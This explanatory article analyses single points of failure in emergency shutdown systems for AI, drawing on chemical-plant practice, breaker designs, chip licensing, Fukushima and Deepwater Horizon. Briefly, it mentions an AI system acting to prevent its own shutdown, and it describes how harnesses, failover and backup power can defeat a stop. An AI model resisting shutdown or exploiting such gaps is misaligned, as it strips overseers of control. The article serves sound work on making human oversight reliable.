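# Single Points of Failure in Emergency Shutdown Systems for AI

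## What an emergency shutdown system consists of and how it can fail

An emergency shutdown system is the chain of people, signals, software and switching equipment that stops a machine when it becomes dangerous to keep running. Refineries and chemical plants have relied on such systems for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. *Safety Instrumented System*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives "emergency shutdown system" as another name for a system of sensors, logic and final control elements that takes a process to a safe state when conditions cross preset limits.

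An emergency shutdown system for AI is meant to stop a model (the trained program that produces answers or actions) or the computers that run it. Politicians and journalists call this a "kill switch"; researchers more often write "off-switch". *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists and officials, uses "off-switch" for any mechanism that effectively shuts a system down. It describes the main difficulty as making the mechanism reliable and fitting it into everything around it.

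An emergency shutdown depends on several things working one after another. Any of them can be a single point of failure, meaning a component, person or shared service whose failure alone prevents the shutdown.

### From trigger to confirmation

A hypothetical company runs an AI service in three data centers, near Dublin, in Ohio and outside Osaka. Customers ask the model questions, and some let it work as an agent, carrying out tasks with their email and files instead of only writing text. One evening a faulty update causes the agents to delete files that nobody wanted deleted. To stop the agents, the company needs six things to go right.

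An emergency shutdown system needs a trigger, which is a sign of trouble that reaches a person or program able to respond. It might come from a monitor that counts deletions or a phone call from an angry customer. An on-call engineer may then decide whether to shut the agents down, or a software rule may suspend them all once deletions pass a set rate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the sequence as detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but notes that an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem. When a person makes the decision, that person is part of the shutdown system, just as a relay is. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive on plants with major chemical hazards, treats the operator this way and typically assumes that, even in a well-designed system, the operator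 will fail to act correctly one time in ten.

The command path carries the decision to the machines. Here it runs from the engineer's laptop through the service that checks her login, across the company network and into the control plane, the software operators use to start, stop and configure a fleet of computers. The final element, at the end of the chain, does the stopping. It could be a circuit breaker, or a small program on each server that ends the model's processes. According to HSE guidance, final elements are frequently the least reliable part of an industrial plant's shutdown system. The guidance concerns valves and contactors (heavy electrical switches), so it applies better to breakers than to software.

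The safe state is the condition that the shutdown has to reach and then hold. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can release the heat, pressure and reactive material that the running process keeps under control, so operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. What counts as a safe state is less settled for AI. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, objects that the Act does not say what counts as one. He points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions still in transit. Song and colleagues add that if the system was driving a vehicle, something else has to take over.

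For the imagined company, a workable definition might be that no copy of the model is running at any of the three sites, no scheduled agent task remains, and nothing starts again until a person restarts it. HSE similarly says that industrial trips should not reset themselves unless someone has adequately justified it.

The last step in a shutdown is confirming that it worked. Under HSE's guidance, a protection system should indicate both that a demand has occurred (an occasion on which the shutdown is needed) and that the necessary actions have taken place. A status page in the company's control room could show "stopped" because the command went out, even though the servers in Osaka never received it. The same guidance advises chemical engineers to make their instruments reveal a failure as directly as possible, for example by measuring the flow of cooling water instead of checking whether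 the pump is on. The equivalent in a data center would be to measure the traffic leaving the servers or the electricity they draw.

### The levels at which a stop can act

The company can interrupt the service at several levels, and every one of them leaves something running.

| Level | What the operator does | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| User access | Refuses logins and new requests | The model, staff use of it, and agent tasks already under way |
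| Running processes | Ends the programs that run the model | The servers, the stored copy of the model, and any software that restarts failed programs |
| Network | Cuts the connections of a server or a site | The model's computation inside the building |
| Computers | Powers off particular servers or chips | Everything else in the building, and the other two sites |
| Electricity | Disconnects a building from the grid and from its own backup supplies | The other two sites, and whatever the agents set going elsewhere |

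A shutdown at one level does not necessarily have the effects of a shutdown at another. Cutting the network isolates the Ohio servers, but the model keeps running on them. Ending the model's processes stops the computation but leaves the network working, so a person or another program can restart them remotely.

A stop at the level of user access blocks users but need not shut down any servers. On June 12, 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

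Agents complicate shutdown at the level of running processes because an agent has two halves. When a model is instructed to send an email, it produces only a request, and a separate, conventional program that holds the email account sends the email. Perez concludes that operators can therefore halt the agent, whatever the model produces, by revoking the program's credentials, closing its account or severing its connection. Stopping the model, however, may not stop the agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today in September 2026 that the surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, can switch to another company's model if the first one becomes unavailable. Since a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere, he concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That conclusion fits an agent whose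 harness is controlled by someone unknown, but it is too strong for the imagined company, which runs both halves itself and knows where they are.

Where the AI is running matters at the lower levels too. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told the same newspaper that stopping AI in one building could be "trivially easy" by pulling a plug, cutting the power or blocking the internet connection. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutdown as relatively straightforward while the AI is confined to data centers, but much more difficult once it has spread across personal computers and other scattered machines.

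*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) specifies that an operator unplugging a data center has to disconnect both its primary and backup power supplies, and warns that this would harm any important non-AI computing in the same building. The operator can avoid that harm by unplugging only certain chips or servers, but then has to know which ones the model is using.

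### Failing to stop, and stopping for nothing

A shutdown system can fail in two ways: it can fail to stop a machine that needs to stop (a failure on demand), or it can stop a machine that should have kept running (a spurious trip).

Perez shows both with the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Nothing in the account suggests that the button was defective; the shutdown failed because nobody decided to press it. The transit authority in Washington had once worried about the opposite failure. It didn't publicize its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and throw riders off balance, and it put up prominent signs only after an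 escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. After the Davis station death, Boston's authority ran a campaign urging people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though one rescue is weak evidence that the campaign worked.

Guarding against one of the two failures generally makes the other more likely. Suppose the company lets any one of three on-call engineers stop the model. The stop then fails only if all three are unreachable, but a mistake by any one of them takes the service down. If the company requires two of the three to agree, one engineer's mistake does no harm, but two unreachable engineers are enough to block a needed shutdown. Safety engineers call such a rule voting and write it as "M out of N", meaning that the machine stops when at least M of N channels signal a stop.

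The same conflict appears in hardware. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that run only while they hold a valid license, so an authority can stop them by not issuing the next one. A broken network link would also keep new licenses from arriving and stop chips that nobody meant to stop. The proposed remedy is to make licenses last long enough, perhaps days, for engineers to restore communication by other means. But a longer license also lets a chip run for longer after the authority has decided to stop it.

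Reducing missed emergencies often means accepting more false alarms, but not always. A more accurate deletion counter would reduce both. The trade-off arises when designers keep the same equipment and change only how readily it trips.

It is hard to say how often real AI systems suffer a failure on demand. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained. In cases of deepfakes and fraud, some practical means of stopping usually existed, but nobody had clear authority to use it. In cases involving vehicles and robots, the means was mostly missing. The figure therefore mainly counts cases in which a link was missing from the start, rather than cases in which an existing link broke.

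### Spare channels and hidden faults

Suppose every stop command in the imagined company passes through one login service in Ohio. If that service is down, engineers can't reach the control plane to stop any site. The login service is a single point of failure. The obvious fix is redundancy, which means having more channels than the minimum needed to stop the machine. A channel is one complete path from trigger to final element. The company might add a second channel in which someone phones a technician at each site to open a breaker by hand.

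The second channel helps only to the extent that it is independent, meaning that the failure of one channel does not make the failure of the other more likely. If the office telephones run over the same company network as the control plane, one network fault disables both. A mobile phone on a public network would be more independent. HSE advises that redundant channels should not share a multicore cable and may need separate routes through the plant. It also lists power supplies, rooms, maintenance procedures and staff among the things that can link supposedly separate systems.

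A common-cause failure occurs when several channels fail from one shared cause. For example, an excavator outside Osaka could cut the single duct that holds both the main and the spare cable. Building channels on different principles or from different designs, known as diversity, protects against some common causes, such as a design flaw. A bug in the control plane can block every software command at all three sites, but it does not affect a breaker operated by a handle.

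According to HSE, diversity adds no protection against random hardware faults, because a second identical part works as well as a different one. Diversity helps when identical parts would all share the same flaw. The guidance describes identical control processors that monitor each other as "extremely vulnerable" to that kind of failure.

A latent fault stays hidden until a test or a demand reveals it. Suppose the hand-operated breaker in Dublin seized two years ago, and nobody knows because nobody has tried to open it since. Dublin then has only one working channel instead of the two it has on paper, so the login service in Ohio is again a single point of failure. HSE therefore treats the chance of a failure on demand as critically dependent on how often staff carry out proof tests, which periodically exercise the shutdown function, and on whether those tests can find the faults that normal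 operation conceals.

### A service built to keep running

AI services are hard to shut down because engineers design them so that no single fault stops them. The engineers run identical copies of the model, called replicas, on many servers. They install software that restarts crashed programs and software that sends customers' requests to another site when one stops responding (automatic failover). They also back up the electricity supply, first with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries, and then with generators.

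When the engineer ends the model's processes in Ohio, the supervising software detects a crash and restarts them. She then takes the Ohio site out of service, but failover moves its customers to Dublin and Osaka, where the same faulty update is also deleting files. When she has a technician disconnect Ohio from the grid, batteries power the servers until the generators start. Each of these automatic responses is correct for an accident but defeats a shutdown. Perez notes that designers of process plants commonly make a loss of power or signal drive the process toward its safe state. In the data center, a loss of grid power instead starts the equipment that keeps the process running.

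The service keeps running as long as any one of the three sites is up, so stopping it requires stopping all three. The redundancy that keeps the service available when two data centers fail also keeps a harmful process running after two have been successfully shut down. The company's shutdown therefore has to reach every replica, switch off the automatic restart, block failover, and cut power from the batteries and generators as well as the grid.

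Sienicki and Sienicki draw a general distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it takes part in. They also note that redundancy can make a shutdown harder or easier. Extra instances of the hazardous process make it harder to interrupt, while an independent fallback for the work customers depend on makes it easier, because that work can continue after the company stops the process. An earlier version of the model, without the faulty update, would be such a fallback. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, could require developers to switch dependent services to a fallback, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

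Without a fallback, the person who decides whether to shut the machine down is under pressure to leave it running. Vermeer observed that stopping one data center stops all the work in it and exposes the company to liability and angry customers, so a company that is not liable for failing to use its switch may have no rational motive to use it. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* adds that when the model is part of another firm's software, it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer makes the decision.

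All these obstacles arise even when the equipment and software work correctly. Song and colleagues note that a system that acted to prevent its own shutdown would be a further difficulty.

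## What happens when the shutdown system loses its own power or signal

An emergency can damage the shutdown system along with everything else. A fire in a data center might burn through the wire between the emergency button and the breaker before anyone reaches the button. The servers will then keep running if the breaker was wired to open when it receives current, but they will stop if it was wired to open when it loses current. Programmers face the same choice when they decide whether a computer should stop on command or when its permission to run expires.

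### One relay and one breaker

A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. While current flows through its wire coil, the electromagnet pulls a small arm against a spring and presses two metal contacts together. When the current stops, the spring pulls the arm back and the contacts separate.

In a de-energize-to-trip design, loss of current causes the shutdown. For example, an electrician might run a constant current through the emergency button and a relay coil, and connect the relay's contacts to a device that lets the breaker stay closed only while it receives voltage. Pressing the button interrupts the current, so the relay's contacts open, the device loses voltage, and the breaker opens, cutting power to the servers. A cut wire, a dead battery or a burned-out coil also interrupts the current, so any of them stops the servers too.

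In an energize-to-trip design, the circuit carries no current until someone presses the button, which sends current to the coil and then to a device that opens the breaker. If a wire in this circuit is cut, the servers keep running and the button looks normal, so the fault goes unnoticed until a test or an emergency.

Manufacturers sell both designs as small attachments for breakers. An undervoltage release opens the breaker when its supply voltage disappears, whereas a shunt trip needs voltage to open it. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between a shunt and undervoltage trip* describes an undervoltage release wired to an emergency-off button as fail-safe because the breaker opens if someone presses the button, the power fails or the wiring is faulty. Neither attachment needs outside power to supply the force that opens the breaker. In the medium-voltage devices described in *Indirect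 releases*, part of a Siemens breaker manual, the breaker's own movement charges a spring, and applying or removing the control voltage only releases that spring.

A partial loss of voltage is harder to deal with than a total one. Schneider Electric's *NS Voltage Trip Releases* gives the limits for one family of breakers. The undervoltage release always trips below 35 percent of its rated voltage, never trips above 70 percent, and may do either in between. The shunt trip needs more than 70 percent. On a 230-volt control supply, those limits are about 80 and 161 volts. If a failing supply sags to 100 volts, a breaker with an undervoltage release may or may not open on its own, but pressing the button will still open it by removing the remaining voltage. A breaker with a shunt trip may stay closed at 100 volts even when someone presses the button.

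The disadvantage of the undervoltage release is that a flicker in the supply can shut down the servers. Schneider Electric sells a delay unit that rides through dips shorter than 200 milliseconds, and the company's *Voltage Releases* describes one adjustable up to three seconds. The delay also postpones a genuine stop, but a few seconds matter little compared with the time needed to telephone Osaka.

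Designs that trip on loss of voltage are uncommon in small breakers. DigiKey's *Introduction to the Shunt Trip Circuit Breaker*, an engineering note from an electronics distributor, suggests this is likely because they need continuous power to hold a spring-loaded mechanism. A shunt trip uses power only for an instant. The coil described in *Shunt Trip*, from a General Electric manual, is rated only for intermittent duty, and when factory-installed it comes with a switch that disconnects it once the breaker opens.

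Engineers who choose a shunt trip can still detect a broken wire before an emergency. They run a current too weak to trip the breaker through the coil, and an alarm sounds if the current stops. Someone still has to respond to the alarm and repair the wire, and the button does not work until they do.

A shutdown must also stay in effect after power returns. *Terms and Definitions*, a chapter of an open electrical textbook, distinguishes circuits that restart automatically after a power cut from those that wait for a person to restart them. Automatic restart suits a sump pump, because a basement may flood if the pump stays off. The imagined company's AI servers need a circuit that waits for a person.

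### Faults that survive the loss of current

A relay can stay closed after its coil loses current if its contacts have welded together. A surge can melt the metal where the contacts touch, and if they fuse as they cool, the spring may be too weak to pull them apart. The coil in Dublin would then be dead, as intended, but the relay would keep powering the breaker's undervoltage release. Two damaged wires that touch can have the same effect by carrying current around the button. The breaker can also jam. In 1983, the breakers meant to shut down a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey stayed closed after their undervoltage devices lost voltage.

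A common remedy for a welded relay is to put two relays in series, so that current has to pass through both sets of contacts to reach the undervoltage release. If one relay welds, the other still interrupts the current. Without a further safeguard, though, nobody would notice the weld. The breaker would open as usual, someone would reset it, and from then on the shutdown would depend on the second relay.

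Monitoring the relays reveals a contact that has welded shut. Each of the two relays has an extra contact, linked mechanically to the main one so that the two can never be closed at the same time. The electrician wires the reset circuit through both extra contacts. After a normal stop, both main contacts are open and both extra contacts are closed, so a technician can reset the breaker. If one main contact has welded shut, its extra contact stays open and breaks the reset circuit, and the servers cannot restart until someone replaces the relay. Manufacturers sell this arrangement in a single housing as a safety relay.

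However, the check happens only when the relays switch. If the Dublin site runs for three years without a stop, one relay could weld in the first year and the other in the third, and the button would fail the next time anyone pressed it. Data centers are unusually exposed to this because their owners try never to switch them off. Schneider Electric advises testing voltage releases regularly, such as every six months. Starting that test from the button would also operate the relays.

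### Watchdogs and permissions that expire

Computers have long had a version of de-energize-to-trip called the watchdog timer. This circuit counts down, and a working program keeps resetting the count before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, the count runs out and the circuit usually restarts the computer.

An ordinary watchdog is a poor emergency stop because it restarts the server, and the company wants the server to stay off. The agents that were deleting files in Dublin, Ohio and Osaka were also not frozen, and a program doing damage can still reset its watchdog on time. To turn the watchdog into a shutdown device, the company would have to send the resets from outside the harmful program, for example from the control room, and make the circuit power the server off and leave it off. A severed link between the control room and Osaka would then stop the Osaka servers instead of leaving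 them running out of reach.

Permissions that expire work the same way. The company can give an agent a credential for a customer's email that lasts 15 minutes, instead of a permanent password, and have a separate service renew it. To stop the agent, the engineer stops the renewals, and within 15 minutes the agent can no longer open the mailbox. She can do this without a working connection to the server where the agent runs. The email provider must keep checking the expiry time, however, because a provider that checks only at login may leave an existing session open for hours.

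Watchdogs and expiring credentials are ordinary technology in 2026, but AI companies' emergency procedures still rely heavily on someone sending a stop command. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI has a monitoring system that alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Responders are to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Stopping is the default, but a person still has to do it. If the alert never reaches the responders, the agent keeps running, just as a breaker with a shunt trip stays closed when its wire is cut. A de-energize-to-trip design would pause the agent automatically after 30 minutes unless a responder cleared it. OpenAI told Axios that it is working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

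### Chips that need a license to run

The most ambitious proposal puts the expiring permission inside the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes an "operating license" for the specialized chips in AI data centers. A security module on each chip would check for a valid license key and block the chip if the key was out of date. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the key periodically.

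*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* explains that its version of the license has to work by expiry because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown location, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. Petrie therefore places thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary operation, such as part of the addition logic, and permits it only while the block has an allowance left.

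The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner. The authority signs a license for that number alone, so nobody can reuse an old license. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance. It then subtracts one for each operation it permits, and stops permitting operations when the allowance reaches zero.

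The block counts operations instead of hours, so the design has no clock that could fail or that someone could set back. "A day's license" therefore covers a day's work at the chip's normal rate. A chip running at half that rate would take two days to use it up, and an idle chip could keep its allowance for as long as the power stayed on. A power cut erases every allowance, so after an outage in Ohio none of the chips could resume work until the authority issued new licenses.

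The authority would also have to issue two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second, under the assumptions Petrie uses to calculate how often a random number might repeat: a million chips, a thousand blocks on each, and two licenses per block per day. If the authority lost every copy of the key that signs the licenses, the chips would be permanently unusable, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. If the network fails, he suggests using satellite links or carrying the licenses to the data center on a storage device.

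How soon such chips could be ready depends on what they have to withstand. CNAS found that much of the necessary technology was already in use. Some commercial hardware already requires a license, and existing AI chips have some parts of the proposed security module. CNAS estimated that leading firms could close the remaining gaps with 18 months to four years of work. But *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives hardware-based monitoring and restriction the lowest grade in its readiness table, which is for technology that lacks even working prototypes or has important aspects still undefined.

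The two assessments differ less than they appear to, because the main unsolved problem is resistance to tampering. CNAS warned that commercial versions are not generally designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists protection against physical attack among the open challenges. A related design would use a separate processor beside the AI chip to enforce rules and prove what the chip had done. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) still called it "a proposed technology". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one form of it could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips.

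A company that wants to stop its own servers has an easier problem, since it has no reason to attack its own chips. It could require licenses in firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a chip) without making the chips tamper-resistant. CNAS proposed firmware licenses as an early step for exported chips. In September 2026, Axios still described the full CNAS scheme as a proposal.

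### A 24-hour license, worked through

Suppose the imagined company adopts licenses that last 24 hours of clock time, and its chips renew them at different times of day, each just before its old license expires. At noon on Monday the company discovers the faulty update and stops issuing licenses. A chip that renewed at 11:59 that morning keeps running until 11:59 on Tuesday morning. About a quarter of the chips have stopped by six in the evening, and about half by midnight. Customers can still reach the model at midnight because failover sends their requests to the remaining chips. The revocation can therefore take up to 24 hours to stop the service.

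Suppose nothing is wrong with the model, but the license server fails at noon on Monday. The same chips stop in the same order. A one-hour outage stops about 4 percent of them, and an outage of more than 24 hours stops every chip at all three sites. Unlike the login service in Ohio, whose failure could block network commands, the license server can fail without preventing a shutdown, but it is now a single point of failure for the service.

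Renewing licenses early helps with short outages. If each chip renews its 24-hour license every 12 hours, it always has between 12 and 24 hours left, so an outage of less than 12 hours doesn't stop any chips. But a revocation also takes at least 12 hours to stop a chip, because a refused renewal has the same effect as an outage, which is that no new license arrives. With a one-hour license, a revocation would stop the agents within an hour, but an hour-long outage would also shut down all three sites.

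Running several license servers protects against one breaking down but creates another way for a revocation to fail. If the company puts a copy in each data center and the order to stop issuing licenses never reaches the copy in Osaka, the chips there can keep renewing their licenses indefinitely. The company could instead require each license to have signatures from two of three servers. The chips would then keep running if one server broke, but a revocation would still stop them if one server missed the order.

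The company would do better to combine license expiry with a direct command. The engineer sends "stop now" over the network, halting every chip it reaches within seconds, and also stops the renewals. If the command fails to reach Osaka, the chips there still stop when their licenses run out, up to 24 hours later. The company can also make the licenses long enough to outlast most outages, because expiry is now the backup.

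### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

Stopping automatically when power or signal is lost is a good rule only where stopping is safe. When a protective circuit lost power at Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, it triggered a command to close valves that the reactor needed open.

When the earthquake struck at 14:46 on March 11, 2011, the emergency shutdown at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 worked, and the control rods went in and stopped the chain reaction. Fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, so the reactor also needed cooling to stay safe. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser for this, with two separate loops. Steam from the reactor flows through pipes in a tank of water, condenses, and returns to the reactor by natural circulation. Opening a valve on the return pipe starts the process. The American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A* puts the water supply of such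 condensers at about eight hours.

*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the Japanese government investigation's interim report, describes a circuit designed to close the condenser's valves if a pipe broke, since a break could release radioactive steam. Sensors compared the pressure on the outer and inner sides of a bend in the pipe. If the ratio exceeded three to one, the circuit cut the current to a relay, and the relay's spring closed a contact that signaled the valve motors to close the valves. Losing battery power also cut the current to the relay, so when the battery panel flooded, the circuit responded as if a pipe had burst.

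The trigger was de-energize-to-trip, so a loss of power signaled the valves to close, but each valve's motor needed power for about 20 to 30 seconds to close it. Batteries powered the motors of the valves outside the reactor's containment, while those inside ran on alternating current. When the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment, these supplies failed at slightly different times. In October 2011 inspectors found one outer valve fully closed, although no operator had closed it. An earlier check of the circuits had indicated that the four inner valves were partly open. The investigators suggested that the inner motors had lost power while closing the valves.

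No one in the control room knew that a loss of power could close the valves. The indicator lamps had gone out, and the crew couldn't remember whether the return valve on loop A, which they had been opening and closing to control the cooling, was open when the power failed. At 18:18, according to the IAEA's *Unit 1 Sequence of Events*, some lamps came back on and showed both outer valves on that loop closed. Operators opened them and saw steam outside, but the steam soon stopped, and at 18:25 they closed the return valve again. The Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* (2017) found that the site director did not realize until about 23:50 that the condenser was not working.

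The working group also concluded, probably too strongly, that valves designed to stay in position when power failed, like those of the equivalent system in Units 2 to 6, would have kept the condenser running for about eight hours and delayed the meltdown. According to both the Japanese investigators and the IAEA chronology, the operators closed the return valve on loop A by hand shortly before the power failed. Loop B had been shut since 15:03, so such valves would have left both loops off.

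But they would have left the inner valves fully open, and a crew that reopened the outer valves at 18:18 might then have got the condenser working. According to the IAEA chronology, the inner valves did stay open, which conflicts with the Japanese inspection. The water level supports the Japanese account, because the tank for loop A was still about 65 percent full in October, compared with the usual 80 percent, and nobody had refilled it. The investigators thought it unlikely that the condenser had cooled the reactor effectively after the tsunami.

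A data center also needs to distinguish between the process to stop and the equipment that makes stopping safe. If the control link fails, the imagined company may want its chips to stop, but it would not want the lost signal to close the cooling valves while the chips are still hot. It has to choose each device's response to a lost signal separately.

### Deepwater Horizon

On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, a loss of power and signal was supposed to trigger the sealing of the well. The explosion and fire on April 20, 2010, killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The last defense was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed in the Gulf of Mexico, and its final element was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut through the drill pipe and close off the well.

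A crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button minutes after the first explosion, but there was no sign that it worked. The preventer also had an automatic function for this situation, called the deadman. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2* (2014) lists three conditions that all had to occur together to trigger it: loss of electricity and communication from the rig, loss of communication between the preventer's two control pods, and loss of hydraulic pressure from the rig. Because all three were required, a single damaged cable could not trigger the deadman and cut the drill pipe.

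Cutting steel pipe on the seabed takes energy, so loss of signal alone could not close the ram. The deadman needed stored hydraulic pressure to drive the blades and batteries to open the valve that released that pressure. The yellow and blue pods each contained two electronic modules, and any one of the four was supposed to be able to complete the sequence. Within a pod, each module controlled one of two coils on the same valve. Each module had its own 9-volt battery, but both coils drew power from a single 27-volt battery, so its failure disabled the whole pod.

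According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, missing or disconnected wires in the blue pod falsely indicated that power and communication from the rig were gone. The pod switched to its battery and waited for the hydraulic pressure to drop. Some time before the accident, this wait drained the battery that the pod needed to respond to a real loss of power and communication.

The yellow pod had a wiring fault too. Its two coils should have pulled the valve open together, but someone had connected one the wrong way round. With both energized, their magnetic fields would have canceled, and the valve would probably have stayed shut. In the Board's reconstruction, the valve opened because one module's 9-volt battery was too weak to work in the cold at the seabed, so only one coil received current.

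The ram then closed on a pipe that had buckled off-center, so the blades could not cut all the way through. They did puncture the pipe, which restarted a flow that another part of the preventer had sealed off minutes earlier. The well did not close, even though one of the four control modules had, by luck, worked.

Other investigators disagreed about much of this. Transocean, which owned the rig, argued that the blue pod's battery ran down after the pod had successfully fired on April 20. Earlier reports held that the miswired yellow valve could open even with both coils energized. The Board traced that belief to the switches on the test equipment used by Det Norske Veritas, the firm that examined the preventer for the federal investigation. When testers thought they were powering one coil, they were powering both, and vice versa. Investigators also disagreed about when the ram closed. Video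 shows that an underwater robot triggered another of the preventer's emergency functions on April 22, so the cut could have happened then, two days after the explosion.

The Board's account of the yellow pod is the better supported, because the Board could draw on the corrected test results and its own experiments with a similar valve. Its account of the blue pod relies more on inference, since nobody tested how or when the wires came loose. Transocean published after all phases of testing were complete, so having seen less evidence does not fully explain its disagreement. The Board described the closure on April 20 as the most likely scenario and said it could not exclude some of the others.

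The faults are more certain than the order in which they occurred. The Board concluded that neither pod's wiring could have passed the manufacturer's factory tests, and that neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required anyone to test the deadman at the time. The nearest equivalent in a data center would be a battery-powered controller that opens the main breakers when it loses contact with the operators. Its battery and wiring would need regular, separate tests because normal operation would never use them.

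### When supply, signal or clock fails

| Design | Power supply fails | Signal or link fails | Clock or timer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undervoltage release | The breaker opens | A cut wire opens the breaker; touching wires may keep it closed | No clock, except in an optional delay unit |
| Shunt trip | The breaker stays closed | The breaker stays closed | No clock |
| Watchdog timer on a server | The server is off, but may start again when power returns | The server restarts, or stays off if designed to | A stopped timer never acts |
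| Chip license lasting 24 hours by the clock | The chip is off; a stored license may still be valid afterward | The chip runs until the license expires, then stops | A stopped clock keeps the license valid forever; a fast one stops the chip early |
| License counted in operations, as in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* | The allowance returns to zero, and the chip needs a new license | The chip runs until it uses up its allowance | No clock; an idle chip keeps its allowance |
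| Fukushima Unit 1 condenser valves | Loss of control power orders the valves to close; loss of motor power stops them where they are | A break in the detection circuit orders the valves to close | The order does not depend on a clock |
| Deepwater Horizon deadman | The sequence can start only if communication and hydraulic pressure are lost too, and then needs charged batteries | The sequence can start only if electricity and hydraulic pressure are lost too | The three triggering conditions do not depend on a clock |

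## Cutting the electricity to a data center

A breaker cuts off only the power that flows through it. A data center has several power supplies that join the building's wiring at different points, so a breaker can open as intended and leave every server running. To stop the servers, an operator has to know where each supply comes in and which breakers lie between it and the servers.

### From the utility line to the rack

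Suppose the servers at the imagined company's Ohio site draw 30 megawatts (MW), about as much as 25,000 American homes. The power arrives from the utility on two high-voltage lines. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear, a row of steel cabinets containing large breakers, splits the supply between two separate paths, A and B. Each path has its own uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), followed by distribution units, cabinets that divide the power among rows of racks. Every server has two power cords, one for each path, and can run on either.

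Diesel generators feed into the switchgear, ahead of the UPSs. When the grid fails, a transfer switch disconnects the building from the utility and connects it to the generators. Some data centers also have gas turbines that run all the time, with the grid as a supplement or with no grid connection.

*Incident Review*, published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes three kinds of UPS. Central units, typically of 2 to 5 megawatts, each use a bank of batteries to power a large block of equipment. Rack-level units of 3 to 4 kilowatts do the same for a few servers. Rotary units use a spinning flywheel instead of batteries to keep a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine. The Ohio site would need 6 to 15 central units on each path, or 7,500 to 10,000 rack-level units in all.

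Most large UPSs also have a bypass, a route around the unit that lets technicians repair it without shutting down the servers. Some switch to the bypass automatically when their electronics stop. Turning off the UPS may therefore leave the servers running directly on grid power.

| Where the operator disconnects | What loses power | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two utility lines | Nothing, if the other line can carry the site | The whole site |
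| Both utility lines | Lights and most cooling, until the generators start | The servers, on batteries and then on generators |
| The generators | Nothing while the grid is live | The whole site |
| On-site turbines | Nothing, if the grid or the generators can take over | The whole site |
| Every UPS, by its own off control | Possibly nothing | The servers, through the bypasses |
| Output and bypass breakers of every UPS on path A | Path A | The servers, through their second cords |
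| Output and bypass breakers of every UPS on both paths | All racks without batteries of their own | The cooling, and any racks with batteries until these run down |
| One distribution unit | One of the two cords on each server in a few rows | All the servers |
| Both power strips in one rack | That rack, unless it has batteries | Every other rack |

Only two of these actions reliably stop any servers: opening all the UPS output and bypass breakers on both paths, and switching off both power strips in a rack. Both fail if the rack contains batteries, because the batteries are downstream of the breakers.

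### Two days on backup power

Suppose the Ohio data center's batteries can carry the servers for five minutes, the generators take ten seconds to reach full speed, and the tanks hold enough diesel for 48 hours. These figures are fairly typical, though sites vary a lot. At noon on Monday, while the agents are deleting customers' files, the company asks the utility to open the breakers on both lines.

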